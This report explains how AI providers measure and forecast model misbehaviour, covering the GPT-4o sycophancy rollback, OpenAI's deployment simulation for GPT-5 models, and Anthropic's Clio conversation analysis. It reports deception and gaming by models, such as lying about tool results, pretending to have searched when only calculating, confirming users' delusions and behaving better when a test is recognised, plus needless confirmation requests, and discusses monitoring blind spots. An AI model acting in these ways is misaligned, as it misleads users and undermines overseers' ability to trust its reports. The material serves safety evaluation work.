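The evidence is strongest for the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, scores sycophancy in answers to a fixed set of messages. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, which it had not done in April, and found it 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

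Those figures need some caution because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained to lower a score will usually lower it, even if the scorer overlooks some kinds of flattery. The drop on live traffic is better evidence, but OpenAI called that result preliminary and does not explain how it graded the answers. OpenAI also measured the improvement against GPT-4o, which was a poor standard.

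Some outside evidence supports the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, and sampling answers one at a time would miss those too. For an update on 3 October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

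Users continued to complain about sycophancy after the rollback. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, mostly after GPT-5's release. People described testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, or checking whether its answer changed when they rephrased a question. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so their data cannot show whether sycophancy had become rarer. Such complaints are also a poor guide to which update caused a change. One user remembered the April version as objective and blamed the versions after May, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

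After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and reported that its new internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The developer who started the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers.

Another rollback suggests that automated monitoring can reveal problems sooner than public complaints, at least for faults that a provider already measures. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 6 June 2025 the company withdrew an update to a different model, o4-mini, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update, meant to improve the length of answers, had been deployed less than a week earlier. By 2026 OpenAI was also estimating before a launch how often a model would produce forbidden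 content on traffic resembling real use, as it describes for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's announcements of updates improved unevenly. On 25 April 2025 it had described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It listed known limitations for a voice update that June, but not for changes of tone in early 2026. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was reducing "teaser-style" phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. It did not explain where the phrases had come from, but they resemble the eagerness to prolong conversations that Model Behavior had noticed in HH.

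OpenAI did give users a choice of personalities. It is harder to tell whether testers' doubts now stop launches, because the release notes cover only models that OpenAI released. OpenAI does not mention an opt-in alpha phase in any entry up to August 2026, though it may have run one without announcing it.

The commercial pressure behind the original decision also remained. In October 2025 Altman announced a ChatGPT personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

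## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour for the GPT-5 models

OpenAI has since begun to estimate how often a new model will misbehave with real users before any of them receive it. Engineers take conversations that people had with the current model, have the new one write the next reply, and count the replies that break the company's rules. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Replaying ordinary messages this way would have reproduced GPT-4o's flattery, but someone would still have had to look for it in the replies.

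Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They work at OpenAI, so the company is evaluating its own work, but they report several unfavourable results.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4.

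1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. Software has already removed identifying information.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the public service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
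4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and write a grader for each, which is a set of instructions for a language model that labels replies. Then they freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader labels is the forecast prevalence of that behaviour.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the two rates.

The graders have to stay the same because a change in them would look like a change in the model. This study used GPT-5, set to reason at length, as the labelling model. For misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

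Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, and a model that notices may behave better. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of traditional tests as tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests.

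The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 the researchers forecast the prevalence of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly misaligned behaviours, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. The list did not include flattery, and the closest categories were emotional reliance, in which the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, and a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusions.

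### Two simpler forecasts to beat

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The first, OpenAI's older method, uses a test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Because these cases are difficult, models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 19 per cent of the harassment prompts, but only 56 of every 100,000 real replies broke the harassment policy. To turn test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category between the logarithm of the score and the logarithm of the real rate, using data from only three earlier models. For the second method, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

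OpenAI registered three hypotheses in advance: that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates, that it would forecast better than Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT replies.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, filed the new forecasts used in the main analysis. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. One correction made Challenging Prompts look better, and the other made the previous model's rates look better.

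### How close the forecasts came

The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Challenging Prompts. These figures cover forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation was right 84 per cent of the time when categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover were included.

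The 92 and 54 per cent are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the older method's six misses concern extremist content, for which every model scored zero, the best possible score, on the test set. The researchers counted these ties as wrong because a tie predicts no direction. Counting them against the test set is fair, since it had become too easy in that category, but without the ties the older method got 7 out of 10 right.

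Predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the outcome, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

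Six of the 20 categories show how much the forecasts varied in quality. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
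| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it did not predict a rise of similar size in emotional reliance, the category closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

The simulation scored slightly worse on average than the assumption that nothing would change, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. The score measures how surprising the observed count is under each forecast. For rare events, the simulation's score minus the old rate's is about r × ln(b/p) + p − b, where r is the observed rate, p is the forecast and b is the old rate. A positive number means the simulation did worse. For calculator hacking the difference is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56. Fabricated facts add a further 100, and lying about tools subtracts 97. The differences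 for the other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The result for this hypothesis therefore depends on three behaviours, and rare but serious ones such as extremism hardly affect it.

The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories. The researchers tested whether luck could explain this by reversing the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. Only 24 of the 512 combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did, which gives a p-value of 0.047. But they had corrected the figures after seeing the outcome, and they write that the result should not count as confirmatory. For the forecasts they had filed before launch, the p-value was 0.13. These were the only forecasts OpenAI made entirely in advance, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

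Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change, and there is some support for this. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight. But OpenAI can't know before a launch which categories will change that much. In eight of the 20 categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was at least 1.5-fold higher or lower than GPT-5.2's observed rate. The actual rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those eight and in the opposite direction in three.

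Part of the forecast error comes from a fixed bias. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, predicting 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the observed rates were 56.0 and 63.4. OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, which removes this bias.

### Why the calculator forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search, appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that launch and concluded that the audit would have found the problem beforehand. They call this limited evidence that the audit works, because the behaviour was common and is the only new misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT that they know of from the period.

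For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the observed rate but only three or four at the forecast rate, a gap too large for chance to explain. A reader of the forecast would have expected the problem almost to disappear, but it tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation of the public service would reproduce the observed rate of misbehaviour, so any gap between the simulated and observed rates measures the simulation's error. They then compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same model and setting, so the difference between them shows the effect of using older conversations.

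The two errors multiply. If poor imitation halves the forecast rate and older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.75 of the true rate, which is closer than the 0.5 that poor imitation alone would give. A good overall forecast can therefore contain two errors that happen to cancel.

With perfect imitation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so poor imitation must have lowered the forecast for calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the public service's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may also be unusually sensitive to this kind of error, because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

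The choice of old conversations also matters, because misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during the period confuse that comparison. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an earlier account for a general audience, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors potentially roughly ten times larger. A median error of that size is small enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies from one that occurs 100 times, but too large to tell whether a 30 per cent increase is real.

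OpenAI already publishes forecasts of misbehaviour at launch. Its safety report for GPT-5.4 estimated that 99.9534 per cent of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later observed 63.4 per 100,000, though the two figures may have come from different graders.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, because it had changed its simulation too much since GPT-5.5. It reports a median error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, but these figures come from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so they measure how well the simulation imitates the service rather than how well it forecasts. OpenAI says it will make a fair comparison a priority for future models.

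The same report forecasts that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce about 40 per cent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 per cent fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10 per cent of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. Up to one in ten categories with no real change could therefore appear to have changed.

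### Whose conversations the simulation uses

The sample covers only part of OpenAI's business. It includes ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and only conversations with the GPT-5 models that reason before answering. It leaves out:

- the API, through which other firms build products on OpenAI's models;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
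- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees' conversations and any conversation with an attached file.

Firms run many of their agents through the API, and programmers give Codex long tasks with real consequences, so the sample has the least data from the settings where copies of a model are most likely to interact with other software.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in 200,000 replies could still have a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000. The threshold in the third hypothesis is higher, at about 2.9 per 100,000, because the researchers assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new behaviours. On a service with 100 million replies a day,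 a behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 2,900 times a day.

If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has roughly a one in ten chance of including at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did with their unsafe copy of a model. This would still fail if the fault appears only when people use an ability that older models lacked.

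The graders are another weak point, because they rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it is harder to infer from its reasoning what it is doing. If that trend continues, a fall in measured deception could mean only that the graders are missing more of it.

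Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of anonymised conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the transcripts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

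Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough outside audit is therefore feasible, and it could compare models from different companies. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Outsiders also couldn't check the forecast after release, because the real rates are in the provider's logs.

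### What a fixed history cannot show

Deployment simulation keeps each conversation as it happened and replaces only the next reply. This is enough to detect faults that occur within a single reply, including rare ones that matter because the models are used so much.

Replaying requests could also help detect shared defaults. A provider could replay 100,000 requests for advice and count how often the old and new models recommend each product. OpenAI points out that the method can measure any property of a model's replies, but none of the 20 categories covers product recommendations. The count would not measure the effect of those recommendations on a market.

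People adapt to a new model, and a replay contains only what they wrote to the old one. Someone flattered by a model may return the next week with a more serious decision, and users who find that a model can handle harder work will give it more of that work. Williams and colleagues have some evidence that this matters little. Using older conversations alone never caused an error of more than about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4, and simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. But they measured GPT-5.4 between 7 and 21 days after release, and it was a modest step from GPT-5.2. They warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with very different abilities. Dependence on a chatbot can also take months to develop, and labelling single replies will not detect its growth.

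Other agents cannot react in a replay. Suppose a purchasing agent negotiates with a seller's agent, and new versions of the two would push each other into a bad deal. The recorded conversation contains the offers that the seller's agent made to the old purchasing agent. The new one can answer the last offer, but the seller's agent never replies. The total treatment effect is a + b, where a is the effect of a person's own agent and b is the effect of everyone else's agents. Deployment simulation can estimate only a, and replaying ten times as many conversations would make that estimate more precise without giving any information about b.

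OpenAI has extended the method to agents by replaying about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, but this limit remains. Letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous, so another language model simulates the tools. It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some online services. In the best version, a model trying to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that as models become more capable, they may recognise simulated tool results and change their behaviour.

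This kind of realism makes crowding harder to detect. If ten thousand copies of a new booking agent would severely slow a ticket website, a simulator that imitates past results will still return the quick responses the website gave before the agents arrived. The forecast is also the same whether OpenAI plans to give the model to 1 per cent of users or to all of them, so it can't reveal a harm that begins only above some share of users.

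Releasing a model in small steps remains the way to find such faults, and OpenAI has had to do this inside the company as well. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

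## Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations in aggregate

Before a launch, OpenAI can forecast how a new model will answer messages that people sent to the old one, but it can only see how people use the new model after release. Studying that use means analysing millions of conversations, which often contain things users would not want an employee to read. In 2024 Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to address this problem. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

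### From raw conversations to named groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the tool works:

1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for overall, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. Software records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns, directly.
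2. A second model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
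4. Claude reads 50 answers from inside each group and 50 similar ones from just outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the group, again without private details.
5. Claude reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups in levels, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

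Analysts can then browse the groups on a map and colour them by language, size or growth. In a million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10 per cent, and smaller ones included dream interpretation and crossword hints. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about 49 dollars, so a provider could afford to do it often.

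### How accurate and how private it is

To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for guessing, and was more than 92 per cent accurate in every language. In a similar set on harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. The researchers think this is partly because Claude is evasive about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations it wrote.

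This test was easier than the real task because the researchers gave Clio the 20 topics to sort conversations into. An analyst looking for something new has no such list. When Clio generated its own categories, most looked sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Accuracy of 94 per cent is good enough to describe what people mostly do with Claude, but not to count something rare. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 19 topics, each topic would wrongly receive about 0.3 per cent of all conversations. A topic that made up 0.1 per cent would then look about four times as common as it is.

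Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of Claude's summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude tended to mention the most harmful request and leave out others.

For the privacy audit, Claude rated text on a scale from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). A score of 2 meant the text could identify a particular organisation or community, and the researchers accepted scores of 3 or higher. About 10 per cent of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, but only about 1.5 per cent of the first summaries did. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The researchers checked the auditing model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it was right 98 per cent of the time.

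The larger an audit's sample, the more reassuring it is to find no leaks. Tamkin and colleagues give the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another, and they don't say how many groups it produced. Their cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations to a group, which would mean 50 groups from the smaller sample or 250 from the larger. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 group descriptions still allows a true leak rate of up to 6 per cent, while finding none in 250 lowers that limit to about 1 per cent.

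### Finding spam networks and watching launches

According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company discovered a network of automated accounts in late September 2024 that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Many of the accounts had asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped the requests. Staff then investigated and removed the accounts. In the same way, they found many accounts using one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

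Anthropic had to switch off part of Clio's privacy design to use it in safety investigations. In these investigations, Clio keeps small groups and groups whose descriptions contain private details, and staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results, and the company doesn't ban anyone on the evidence of a group alone. Anthropic still had both the full and the reduced privacy designs in late 2025, when its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* told users that employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio for research.

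Clio can still miss small-scale abuse. If it sorted a million conversations into 10,000 groups, the average group would hold 100, and twenty near-identical spam requests would probably be grouped with ordinary marketing questions and go unnoticed. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of groups it uses, because abusers could use it to work out how much traffic they could send without forming a group of their own.

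Anthropic also used Clio to watch for problems it hadn't predicted. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Anthropic says the analysis helped it refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. It doesn't say how soon after the launch it found anything, so it is hard to tell whether Clio found problems faster than waiting for complaints would have. Before the US elections that November, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics or voting, and staff reviewed the groups Clio sorted them into. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

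Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's automated safety filters. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and found a correlation of 0.71 between each group's average rating and the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The filters often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

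### Changes to the tool by 2026

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, three outside research institutions used it to run studies they had designed, in a pilot that Anthropic hopes to expand. Anthropic did an additional privacy audit of the data it shared with them.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers mainly wanted to know what people used Claude for. More recently, they have defined a harmful pattern in advance and counted how often it occurs, using much stronger models to read the conversations.

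### Counting conversations that could mislead users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, call this possibility "disempowerment potential". They measure potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe or do.

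They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and Clio grouped and described the cases. The rates below are per 100,000 conversations. The severe rate for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, which gives it as 1 in 6,000.

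| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Signs that the distortion had happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 76 | 48 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | 10 to 100 | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | About 17 | 18 |

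The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the figure for actions can be higher than the number of severe cases. In one group of conversations, users built up stories of being stalked or under surveillance while Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, users sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic partners or relatives, then soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

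Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

These rates are rough. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, though, a "moderate" and a "severe" rating count as agreement, so the number of severe cases could be well off. The screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the next step.

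### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs up or down for longer. To look back a year, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

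Part of the rise came from people talking more about risky subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate conversations. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about, which would increase the share of other kinds of feedback. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and the researchers would expect a new model by itself to cause a sudden jump.

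An A/B test at launch could have helped settle this, because random assignment gives both versions the same mix of users. Suppose the old model produces 76 severe cases of distorted belief per 100,000 conversations and the new one produces 114. With 100,000 conversations for each, the expected gap would be almost three standard errors. A test of a week or two would still miss any part of the rise that came from people gradually growing more comfortable with Claude.

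Anthropic had the rated conversations all along, even without an A/B test. The sharp rise came around June 2025, and Anthropic published the study about seven months later, in January 2026. Staff may have noticed the rise earlier without saying so.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average when there were signs that the person had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. OpenAI had trained its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on ratings of this kind, and a company that trains on them may reward the conversations that mislead people most.

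Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, would have the same effect. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose the best. Having more answers to choose from made little difference to how disempowering the chosen ones were, so this part of the training neither encouraged nor reduced the problem.

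### Can group descriptions leak private text?

Clio's privacy depends on keeping identifiable information out of its descriptions. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, shows how a careless design can fail to do this. He planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 60 per cent of 3,000 artificial conversations. (He calls these strings canaries, but they are unrelated to canary releases.) He then sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

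Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The test favoured this fix because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta didn't test the two measures separately. He also points out that deletion rules like these miss descriptions that identify someone without using a name.

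His results don't apply directly to Clio, which summarises every conversation before it describes a group and never quotes users. But they show that hiding the raw conversations is not enough on its own. Clio's minimum group size is stricter in one respect, because it counts accounts as well as conversations, whereas 25 conversations could all come from one person. Its other safeguards are mostly instructions to Claude, and nobody can prove that Claude will always follow them.

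Differential privacy is a way to get a provable limit. It requires that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. If M is the analysis, D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one person, and S is any set of possible results, then

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

ε sets how strict the rule is. At ε = 0.1, one person's taking part can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, whatever else a reader knows about that person. For a count, the analyst can achieve this by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 14 if each person adds at most one to the count. That noise barely affects a count of 10,000 people but can obscure a count of 20.

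Tamkin and colleagues say they did not use differential privacy because Clio produces rich text descriptions, and noise can't be added to a sentence as it can to a number. Urania, a 2025 design by Google researchers, avoids this problem. It uses differentially private methods to group conversations and select keywords for each group, then has a language model write the description from the keywords without seeing the conversations. The descriptions lose some detail, because a telling phrase that only a few people used will rarely survive.

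The protection also weakens with repeated use. Under the simplest accounting, 52 weekly reports at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 5.2, so one person's data could make a result up to about 180 times as likely.

A larger difficulty for safety work is that the rule also hides small groups. At ε = 0.1, ten people together can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A report that protects ten patients with a rare disease therefore also nearly hides ten accounts running a fraud. Anthropic keeps a separate version of Clio for safety, which relies on access controls rather than the tool's design to protect users' privacy.

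### Who checks Claude's judgement?

In Clio, Claude summarises its own conversations, describes the groups, rates the harm and checks for private details. If Claude treats its own flattery as ordinary warmth, it will miss that flattery at every step. Some of its judgements are already known to be unreliable. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed Claude's grading of answers in the preference-model test, they found cases where it graded identical advice differently depending only on whether the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

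This objection has some partial answers. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's in both studies. In the 2024 study, Claude and the human raters judged how concerning 200 conversations were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so others can repeat the ratings with a different model on conversations they have access to. Anthropic also published a result that reflects badly on its own product. A stronger check would be to have another company's model, running inside Anthropic's secure systems, rate the same sample.

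Outsiders still can't see the conversations, and after Anthropic deletes them, Anthropic can't repeat a study on the same data either. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. The 2026 pilot let outside researchers choose the questions, but they still had to rely on Anthropic's tool. Researchers could use public collections of conversations instead, but those represent real use poorly. Tamkin and colleagues found that requests for image-generator prompts made up a large share of WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI's researchers also used.

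### What grouping separate conversations can miss

The question Claude answers in the first step determines what the groups can show. Suppose Anthropic had accidentally made Claude as flattering as the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. If the question was what the user had asked for, requests for help with a business plan would form the same group whether Claude had called the plans brilliant or flawed. Clio could detect the flattery only if an analyst thought to ask how Claude had replied.

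A shared default would be even harder to spot. If Claude began recommending one brand of running shoe to everyone, Clio's summaries would omit the brand, because Claude is instructed to leave out proper nouns when writing them. Here too, an analyst could ask directly about the brand, but only if they already suspected a problem.

In 2025, Anthropic analysed conversations in which people sought emotional support or companionship. It did not examine extreme usage patterns or whether Claude reinforced delusions, which it called "a critical area for separate study". Sharma and colleagues later found that the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs was by confirming what they already believed.

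Clio also doesn't show links between conversations. Sharma and colleagues rated one transcript at a time because of privacy rules. Someone who asks Claude to make a small decision every day for months could produce a hundred conversations that each look mild. If two people's copies of Claude negotiated with each other, Clio would treat the two sides as unrelated conversations and probably put one in a group about buying and the other in a group about selling.

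Chat logs rarely show whether people acted on what they read, so Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of distortions that actually happened as minimums.

Clio's published results cover only individual users of Claude's website and app. They exclude business customers and the API, and therefore many of the agents that firms run. The safety version covers some API traffic, but not that of trusted organisations whose contracts say that Anthropic keeps none of their data. Clio also can't find rare events, such as a single catastrophic misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

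### Labelling the model's replies instead

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft propose a narrower method that labels eight behaviours in the model's replies that could contribute to psychological harm, without trying to judge whether a conversation harmed anyone. Four of the behaviours are claims by the model to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and helping to invade someone's privacy.

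The version that needed the least computation while still working well has two stages. A simple statistical model scores every reply, and a large language model checks only those that score high. In tests on replies that a person had labelled, 86 per cent of the flags were correct and the system caught 76 per cent of the cases, on average across the eight behaviours. On WildChat, the first stage cut the large model's checks by 97.1 per cent. This makes it practical to run on far more traffic than a method that processes every conversation in full.

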